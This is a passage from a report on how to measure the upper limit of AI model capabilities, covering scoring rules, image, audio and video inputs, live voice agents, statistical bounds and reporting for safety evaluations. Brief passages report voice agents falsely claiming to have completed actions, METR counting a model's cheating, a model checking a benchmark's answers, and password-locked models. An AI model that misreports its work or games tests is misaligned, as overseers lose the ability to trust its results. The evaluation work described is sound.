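The scoring rule alone accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the headline figures, because Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% in the same run that gave it 20.6%. The other 18 points don't measure the difference between the models either. According to Steel.dev, which collects published results, the August version changed both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI also reports the best score it got at any level of reasoning effort.

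OpenAI's own table gives a better comparison. On the same offline tasks, it lists partial scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't include full completion rates, so we can't tell how many tasks Astra finished. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran Opus 5 and Sol itself. Steel.dev lists Snorkel's results as 31.4% full completion and 68.3% partial for Opus 5, and 27.3% full and 62.7% partial for Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 has higher figures, 41.7% full and 77.9% partial, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading.

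Developers also differ in how they report repeated runs. Anthropic's partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5 is an average over five runs, while Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three, so chance variation between runs raises Gemini's score.

Someone who wants to hand over a whole job needs the full completion rate, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses in its chart. For a safety evaluator, a high partial score with low full completion can still be a warning, because a person might be able to supply the few missing steps. The evaluator should report both scores and list the checks the agent failed, since a failed check may reflect a wrong date or a failure at the hardest part of the task.

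### A safety test that needs images

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. The report gives its model's score on only the remaining 107 and warns that this score doesn't represent performance on the whole benchmark.

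A model's text-only score can be far from its score on the full test. A model that answered 64 of the 107 text questions correctly would score 60% on them, but its score on all 279 questions could be anywhere from 23%, if it failed every image question, to 85%, if it answered all of them correctly. An evaluator who needs to rule out a dangerous level of skill can't assume that the model would fail the image questions, and has to run those 172 questions with suitable resolution and image tools.

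Even the full test measures knowledge of practical virology, not the ability to carry out an attack. Many participants in the trial with novices never uploaded an image, so a high score on image questions would be better evidence of what a skilled user could get from the model than of what most beginners would get.

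## Audio and video

Recordings often lose more detail than photographs before they reach a model. Software may replace speech with a transcript, or keep only one frame per second of video. As with a shrunken image, the task may depend on the lost detail, such as a tone of voice or a quick movement.

### Two ways to take in sound

In a *cascade*, a transcriber turns speech into text, and a language model answers from the text. A *direct-audio model* takes in the sound itself. A plain transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and background noise, and it may garble overlapping speech. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for audio models, includes questions that a transcript can't answer, such as whether two speakers are the same person.

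The two designs also make different mistakes with words. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from noisy recordings. In one, the transcriber wrote "Feet down" for "Heat down", and the text model then chose the wrong action. In another, a direct-audio model identified the type of request correctly but changed "rap" to "rock".

A model that receives the tone of voice may not use it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared three open direct-audio models with cascades built on the same language models. One of the audio models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade when sorting news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time.

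On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the three open models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. A cascade with a different language model scored 51.8% from the words alone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which takes in sound directly, matched the cascade on emotion and beat it on sarcasm, by 68.1% to 60.0%. Gemini may have done better on sarcasm because it used the speakers' tone or because it had a better language model.

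Studies conflict on which design handles noise better. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative fell by 10.2 points and the cascade's fell by 2.6. But *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that a direct-audio model beat a similar cascade at every noise level, with the largest lead in the worst noise. Both cascades transcribed speech with Whisper, which may handle English better than Korean. Evaluators should try both designs, and could also give a direct-audio model a transcript along with the recording.

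### The same questions in speech and in text

Models usually reason worse in speech than in text, but the size of the gap depends on which models a study compares. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu et al., 2025) converted 2,931 questions from text benchmarks into speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) gave text and voice agents the same 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) ran small text models and speech models through the same scenarios, and two of the speech models were built on one of the text models.

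| Study and task | Systems compared | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, competition mathematics | GPT-5 and GPT-realtime | 74.8% | 6.1% |
| Lin and colleagues, factual questions | GPT-5 and GPT-realtime | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Ray and colleagues, customer service with clear audio | GPT-5 and three commercial voice agents | 85% | 31–51% |
| Ray and colleagues, customer service with clear audio | GPT-4.1 and the same voice agents | 54% | 31–51% |
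| *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, how often the model asked its partner for something it needed | Two text models and three speech models | 68–90% | 16–39% |

The mathematics gap of almost 69 points may partly reflect reasoning time, because GPT-5 could reason at length before it answered, while GPT-realtime was designed to reply quickly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of speech. The customer-service results suggest that reasoning time matters a lot. In text, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 31 points below GPT-5. The best voice agent scored only 3 points below GPT-4.1.

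According to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average gap between speech and text was 3.1% on tasks with low or moderate reasoning demands and 19.7% on tasks that needed more reasoning. An evaluator who measures the gap only on less demanding tasks could therefore badly underestimate it.

Models score higher on some tasks when they receive speech instead of text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 97.0% with speech and 26.7% with text on questions about words that sound alike. Part of the difference came from answer formats. Across the whole benchmark, the scorer couldn't parse 257 of the model's 2,420 answers to text input, compared with one of its answers to speech. But formatting can't explain a gap as large as that of another model, MiniCPM-o, which scored 95.0% with speech and 35.6% with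 text even though the scorer could parse all but four of its answers to text.

Newer voice models reason better than the ones in the table. backlist, which collects posts about AI, lists a May 2026 result of 96.6% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) explains that the questions come from an older text benchmark. A high score on them doesn't show that the gap has closed on harder problems, such as competition mathematics.

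### How video becomes frames

Models usually receive video as a series of still frames, sometimes with the soundtrack or subtitles. Google samples one frame a second by default for its Gemini models, so a ten-minute video becomes 600 frames. If an event lasts $d$ seconds and starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

$$\min(1, rd),$$

where $r$ is the number of frames a second. At one frame a second, an event lasting 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in any frame. Even then, a single frame may not be enough, because it takes at least two to show which way something moved.

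The cost depends on how many frames the evaluator sends and how many tokens each one takes. Fora Soft, a software company, cites Google's October 2026 guide for Gemini's rates: 258 tokens a frame, or 66 at low resolution, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. For a ten-minute video with sound, that gives:

| Frames a second | Frames | Chance of catching a 0.3-second event | Tokens at low resolution | Tokens at higher resolution |
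|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 30% | 58,800 | 174,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 60% | 98,400 | 328,800 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 100% | 177,600 | 638,400 |

Rates vary between models. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens a frame for one model, for example.

Many tests limit the total number of frames, which makes sampling sparser in longer videos. Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* reports scores from at most 256 frames on all but one benchmark. For a ten-minute video, that is one frame every 2.3 seconds, so an event lasting 0.3 seconds has a 13% chance of appearing in a frame. With 32 frames, the chance is under 2%.

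### More frames or better-chosen ones

Sampling more frames is the simplest remedy. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 115 video benchmarks, 30 of which have videos averaging at least five minutes. On 18 of those 30, larger frame budgets raised the score by at least 5 points, and on 9 the score was still rising at the 600-frame limit.

Sharper frames can help more than extra ones. When Song and colleagues varied resolution and frame count with the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, higher resolution helped more on 11 benchmarks and extra frames helped more on 3. On the rest, the gains differed by less than 5 points. In the table above, four low-resolution frames a second cost about as much as one sharper frame, so an evaluator with a fixed budget should compare the two.

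Another method chooses frames by their relevance to the question. If the question is about a red car, a search program can find likely shots of it and skip the rest. *VideoBrain* (2026) combines such a search with sampling at chosen times. It used fewer frames than FrameThinker, an agent that samples evenly, and scored 4.7% higher on LVBench, a benchmark of long videos. The two systems were also trained differently, so the choice of frames may not account for the whole gain.

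### Searching a video with tools

An agent can skim a video first and then examine the interesting parts closely. To find a 0.3-second event, it might locate the right five seconds and sample them at ten frames a second, which takes 50 frames. Google released a version of this for Gemini in September 2026. Doshi and Lučić (2026) report in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* that it uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7%. PPC Land points out that these figures come from different benchmarks, and that the benchmark with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy.

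Tools made a bigger difference on 840 hard questions that Song and colleagues selected from existing benchmarks:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, fixed set of frames | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% |
| Human volunteers | 55.0% |

On matched questions, tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by 19.8 points. That gain includes the benefit of better video, because the agents worked from two frames a second while the fixed version received at most 512 small frames at one a second. The comparison between companies' models is less certain because Claude Opus 5 also checked the benchmark's answers. Claude Fable 5.1 extracted far more images than GPT-6 Astra but scored lower, so viewing more images wasn't enough by itself.

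### Transcripts and merged notes

Adding a transcript lets a model find the relevant moment by searching the dialogue. With subtitles, the agent in *VideoSeek* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had the best score on LVBench while viewing about 1/300 as many frames as the next-best agent. Transcripts can also hide the benefit of better frames. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) describes a sampling method that beat a denser one by 2.15 points with half the frames, but the advantage disappeared when both had subtitles.

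If a recording is too long for the context window, the evaluator can split it into parts, have the model write timestamped notes on each part, and then have it answer from the merged notes. One agent in *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark about long films, searches captions that cover ten seconds each, which makes 720 captions for a two-hour film. The parts should overlap so that boundaries don't split events. The model should also be able to go back to the original recording, because notes written before the question may leave out a detail needed to answer it.

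Captions can preserve a surprising amount of the information in a video. Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 captions of 32 frames from each video. On 23 of 78 benchmarks, it came within 5 points of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which saw the frames. Claude may have made up for missing detail with better reasoning, so this result doesn't show that captions contain everything a model could get from the video.

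### Checking whether the model used the video

A model may answer a video question correctly without the video. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), which is about caring for people with dementia, six of twelve models got their highest score with no frames. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered every question about clinical safety correctly from the text alone, because general medical knowledge was enough.

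Song and colleagues use a series of controls, each of which removes something a model should need. They compare the best control's accuracy, $a$, with the accuracy $s$ of a model that receives the video normally. The benchmark fails their test if

$$a \ge s - 5,$$

with both scores in percentage points.

The most useful controls are:

- **No video.** Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 failed the test before any model received a frame. In 17 of them, the wording of the answer options or the position of the correct one was enough.
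- **One frame.** A single frame came within 5 points of the normal score on 8 of 78 benchmarks.
- **Shuffled frames.** On 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their normal accuracy when the frames were out of order, so most of those questions barely test the sequence of events.
- **Subtitles alone.** *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* reports that Qwen3-VL-4B scored 61.56% from transcripts on a popular benchmark, Video-MME, and 63.13% from 256 frames without subtitles.

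The normal scores in the audit mostly came from Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames and no tools. A better set-up might raise those scores enough for some of the failed benchmarks to pass. Evaluators should therefore repeat the controls with the model and set-up they are testing. As with images, the prompt should ask the model to guess when it is unsure. *VideoOdyssey* (2026) does this in its prompts for video alone, video with subtitles and video with sound.

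Evaluators can fairly give a model subtitles if the intended user would have them. Someone who wants to know what a lecturer said doesn't care whether the model looked at the slides. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can learn a laboratory technique by watching a video should exclude questions that can be answered from the narration alone.

### Live conversation

In a *full-duplex* conversation, a system can listen and speak at the same time. It has to decide when the other person has finished, when to stop talking, and which sounds to ignore. Ray and colleagues tested this with simulated customers, first with clear American speech and then with noise, varied accents and interruptions:

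| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, clear conditions | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Tasks completed, realistic conditions | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Average reaction time | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| How often the agent interrupted, per customer turn | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Distracting sounds and remarks correctly ignored | 54% | 6% | 57% |

OpenAI's agent responded to every customer turn but also to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and aside to someone else. On shopping tasks, accents alone lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by 1. The accents were synthetic, and real ones might affect the agents differently.

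A small mistake early in a call can make the task fail. Agents often misheard a customer's name or email address, even when the customer spelled it letter by letter, and then couldn't get past the identity check. Other agents claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as updating an address. Two reviewers examined 91 failed conversations and attributed 79% of the failures in one group and 90% in the other to the agent rather than the simulated customer.

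These agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, but later tests find similar problems. In *DuplexWorld* (2026), no voice system completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any of six simulated settings. In the setting where events continued while the agent talked, none completed more than 53.3%. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), when users changed their requests partway through, the best of five commercial agents delivered 55% of the results the users still wanted. After an interruption, four of the five left out at least 23% of the information they should have given.

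More reasoning can improve a speech model's answers, but it delays the reply. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at high effort, where it reasoned best. Conversation works better with delays under half a second. An offline test doesn't limit the delay, and the speaker never interrupts or changes the request.

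GPT-Realtime-2's results show how far scores on the two kinds of test can differ. In June 2026 it led an index from Artificial Analysis (2026) with 77.2%. The index gave equal weight to Big Bench Audio, the tasks from Ray and colleagues, and a test of conversational timing. If the model's 96.6% on Big Bench Audio went into that average, its other two scores averaged about 67.5%.

An evaluator worried about phone fraud needs to test live conversations, while one worried about someone extracting secrets from stolen recordings can test offline and give the model more time. To find the best live performance, the evaluator should also let the voice model pass difficult questions to a text model. Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 doing the reasoning and a faster model turning that reasoning into speech. Accuracy improved but stayed well below GPT-5's in text, partly because the faster model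 made errors when explaining the answers.

### Developers' own tests

Google's comparison of fixed and agentic video processing comes from a product launch and did not test dangerous capabilities. We have not checked the 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, for maximum-capability tests of audio and video, so we don't know which developers have run them. Interpreting a score from such a test requires knowing the frame rate, the limit on frames, the resolution, and whether the model had sound, subtitles or tools.

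## Estimating the ceiling and reporting it

An evaluation gives a score for the set-ups that the evaluators tried, but a safety decision also depends on set-ups that nobody has tried. Evaluators can estimate how well the model would do in those by using statistics, extending a curve, or adding a margin for methods that don't exist yet. Later, they can check whether another team got better results from the same model.

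### What sixty failures prove

Suppose a model fails a task in 60 independent attempts. If its true chance of success per attempt is $p$, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%. For $n$ failures, it is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which for 60 failures gives 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

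A bound of 4.9% sounds reassuring, but a model with that success rate would succeed at least once in 100 attempts 99% of the time. Sixty failures therefore tell an evaluator almost nothing about an attacker who can try 100 times and recognise a success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with $k$ attempts has at most a chance $q$ of succeeding, the evaluator needs

$$n = k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

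failures and no successes. For 100 attempts, ruling out a better-than-even chance takes about 430 failures, and ruling out a chance above 5% takes about 5,840.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 60 failures come from 10 tasks with six attempts each. If the model always solves some tasks of this kind and always fails the rest, the repeats add no information, and the evaluator has only 10 observations. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can solve is then 26%.

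Prompts differ too, and a few unusual ones may be far more likely than the rest to bring out a dangerous answer. A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release, but users will send millions, and the worst of those is likely to be much worse than the worst in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) studies this problem by estimating each test prompt's probability $p$ of producing the unwanted output. When that output is a particular piece of text, the model's log-probabilities give $p$ directly, even if the text would almost never appear in a sample.

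They then converted each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and looked at the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they could extend the line to prompts rarer than any in the test.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size, and under the straight-line rule it does so again with each further factor of ten. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of at least $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would have at least 1.7%. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing.

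Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But the method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it is better suited to predicting how a model will behave with millions of ordinary users than with a skilled attacker looking for the worst prompt.

### Extending the budget curve

If a model's score rises steadily with its token budget, evaluators can estimate its score with a larger budget. Suppose a model solves 30% of its tasks with 1 million tokens, 38% with 2 million, 46% with 4 million and 54% with 8 million. It gains 8 percentage points with each doubling, so extending the trend in a straight line gives 78% at 64 million tokens. But the same line gives 102% at 512 million, which is impossible.

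A curve that can't exceed 100% is safer, and one way to get one is to extrapolate the log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of tasks solved. In this example, the log-odds rise by about 0.32 in the last doubling of the token budget. If they kept rising at that rate, the model would solve about 75% of the tasks at 64 million tokens and 89% at 512 million. The two methods nearly agree three doublings beyond the data but are 13 points apart after six. The evaluator can test a method by fitting it without the largest budget and checking how well it predicts the score at that budget.

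Neither method can predict a sudden plateau, which may come from limits the evaluators set and not from the model. For instance, McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens each time the scaffold called the model, whatever the total budget, because published scores on Humanity's Last Exam had peaked at about that setting. That setting may not be the best one for a long hacking task.

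An evaluator who finds a plateau should therefore record why each run ended, then relax the most common limit and rerun a few tasks. If most runs ended because the agent repeated its answer, for example, more tokens won't help, but a different scaffold or some feedback might. McFadyen and colleagues say they chose simple, general methods to establish a lower bound and did not try to get the most out of each model.

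### A margin for methods that don't exist yet

A model with public or stolen weights may stay in use for years, while people keep finding better ways to use it. Evaluators who want to account for this need a unit for measuring the improvement.

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If $P(C)$ is the score of an ordinary model trained with compute $C$, and some method raises the score of a model trained with $C_0$ to $P'$, the gain $G$ satisfies

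$$P(G \cdot C_0) = P'.$$

Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 5 points on a test, and a new scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. The scaffold improves the score as much as two doublings would, so $G$ is 4.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would be needed to match the improvement from each method they surveyed. For most methods the answer was more than 5 times as much, and for some it was more than 20 times. AISI quotes this range for the effect of elicitation. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

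The choice of margin within that range can decide the result. If the model that scores 40% would need extra safeguards at 55%, a fivefold gain would bring it to about 52% and a twentyfold gain to about 62%. The evaluator has to say which margin is right, and the 2023 survey is a weak basis for choosing. It used published results instead of new experiments, and researchers mostly publish methods that worked. Gains from two methods may also overlap, so multiplying them can exaggerate the total. But the survey may also understate what is possible now, because it predates models that reason at length and agents that work for hours.

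Some of the surveyed methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, now add little because developers have built them into training. A margin should therefore be based on recent gains on similar models and tasks.

Recent gains are easier to express in months of progress than in training compute. When AISI raised the token budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's time horizons. At that rate, the larger budget was equivalent to about 11 months of progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses a doubling time of six or seven months, which would make it 17 to 20 months. These conversions are rough because AISI's tasks and success threshold differ from METR's, but they suggest that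 a margin of a few months could be too small to cover a change in one setting.

### Checking old estimates

METR recommends testing an evaluation in hindsight. Another team can try to raise the same model's score, and evaluators can compare their projections with what agents later achieved.

Several cases described earlier amount to unplanned checks of this kind. Better setups multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt score on buffer overflows by 14, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 2.9, and Claude Opus 4.5's score on the original, partly faulty SWE-Bench Pro tasks by 1.2.

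These three cases don't show that elicitation gaps are usually large or that they are shrinking. Large gains may be overrepresented in published work, because a team that spends a month failing to improve a model's score may publish nothing. METR's comparison of Claude Code with ReAct is a useful exception because it found no significant gain. A later forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that METR underestimates models by leaving out Claude Code and Codex. Engineers' experience may support that argument for interactive work, but METR's tests do not support it for the autonomous runs that its time horizon measures.

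A planned check would be more informative. Before publishing, the evaluators would give a second team the same model and development tasks, with a fixed amount of time and money, and agree to publish the result even if the score didn't rise. Evaluators can also test their method before using it on a new model. METR suggests applying it to a well-known reference model, to see whether the score is reasonable, and to a password-locked model whose full ability is already known.

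Projections have often been too low. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the 50% time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full estimated range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra scored so close to the top of the test, but even 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

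The forecast in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is harder to score. In January she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. In June METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, so the model was either still below her 24-hour forecast or already far above it.

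### Why the strongest models are harder to measure

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, concludes that the skills most relevant to AI research are advancing fast and have become harder to measure. This is partly because there are too few tasks that the best models fail. Evaluators can bracket a model's ability only if it solves the easier tasks and fails the harder ones. According to Lee, the hardest tasks in METR's earlier set took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them. The confidence interval for the estimate of its ability ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

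Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, if METR could find enough experienced programmers who were free for a month. Evaluators can guess the times instead, and Cotra notes that METR already does this more often for its long tasks than for its short ones. This makes the data least reliable for the long tasks, which the estimates for the strongest models depend on.

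Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the same tasks would still separate strong models if METR required 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. A higher threshold is useful for judging whether a model is reliable, but it helps less with estimating a ceiling, because an attacker who can retry may be satisfied with a method that works one time in ten.

METR has also tried a measure without a fixed maximum score. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, the *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews and a model's estimates to put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

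Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checks showed that the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. A stronger model could always gain more, so the measure won't run out of hard tasks as quickly. But it covers a single project that people had already optimised heavily, and METR calls the human cost very uncertain.

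The hardest capabilities to measure involve judgement. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's update found continued exponential growth on some capabilities but weaker results on work that requires judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many designs they scored. Under the formula for zero successes, the upper bound on the rate of useful designs would be 26% if they scored 10 and 3% if they scored 100.

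Elicitation is also harder on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning and picking the best of many attempts both need a way to check answers, and nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is good. A low score on an open-ended task is therefore weaker evidence of a low ceiling than the same score on a programming task, where evaluators can try more methods.

### High scores and ordinary work

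Some critics think evaluators already overstate what models can do, and their best evidence comes from the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives a success rate of 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour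 research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares such data with benchmark-based forecasts. He calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert a general capability index into METR's time horizon are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's workplace figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

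Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. Even if that accounted for a full factor of ten, the benchmark-based estimates would still be three to four times too long. The tasks also differ. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: its tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents, and rarely require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake.

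OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they moved on to harder problems, the workplace success rate would understate the progress. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also converted from an index, so an error in the conversion would make the gap look wider or narrower than it is.

More basically, the two kinds of figure measure different things. OpenAI's 46% describes what happens when busy researchers hand over their work, whereas a ceiling is what a model could do for someone who repaired the failures and tried again. If every task had a 46% chance of success, three independent attempts would solve 84% of them. If the agents could always do 46% of the tasks and never the rest, three attempts would still solve 46%. OpenAI's average is consistent with both cases, so it can't show that the ceiling is low. Likewise,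 a high benchmark score can't show that the agents save researchers much time.

This reply works well for hacking, where one success can do the damage, but less well for the automation of AI research. OpenAI's researchers have strong reasons to get the most from their agents, and excellent access to them. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400, and use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000. These researchers already put a great deal of effort into elicitation, so their results are closer to a ceiling for real research than those from an ordinary office would be. Anyone forecasting how soon AI will automate that work should give Naam's figures more weight than a time horizon alone.

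### What the report should contain

METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare two things. The first, described earlier, is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The second is that any safety margin they used is large enough that their projection for more elicitation, scale or time won't significantly underestimate the model's real capabilities.

Both declarations are opinions, and readers can judge them only if the report contains the evidence. A useful report would include:

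- the exact version of the model, the evaluators' access to it, and which safeguards were on
- the user whose effort they meant to match, and the prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning they tried, with the staff time and money spent
- scores on the development and test sets, including scores from an ordinary baseline set-up
- success at several token budgets, the number of attempts, and the reasons why runs stopped
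- an explanation for every test run that fell short of full marks, and every warning sign such as memorisation or uneven scores
- the result under each reasonable way of counting cheating, broken tasks and refusals
- for tasks with no successes, the upper bound and the number of attempts an attacker could make
- the safety margin, the evidence for its size, and the events that would require a new test
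- any facts the evaluators accepted from the developer without checking, and any text the developer approved or removed

Information from the developer matters because outsiders can't check everything. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A reader who doesn't know that METR used such answers as evidence will think the evaluation was more independent than it was. Redactions have a similar effect. Naam says Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its November report on whether AI is speeding up work at the company.

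METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol covers much of this list well, including the evaluators' access, the different ways of counting cheating and OpenAI's approval of the text. But METR had no robust measurement, so it could not give a firm ceiling, and its judgement of the risk relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. To check that judgement, a reader also needs to know how OpenAI elicited those scores, in more detail than the company gave in its vague account of its earlier GPT-5 tests.
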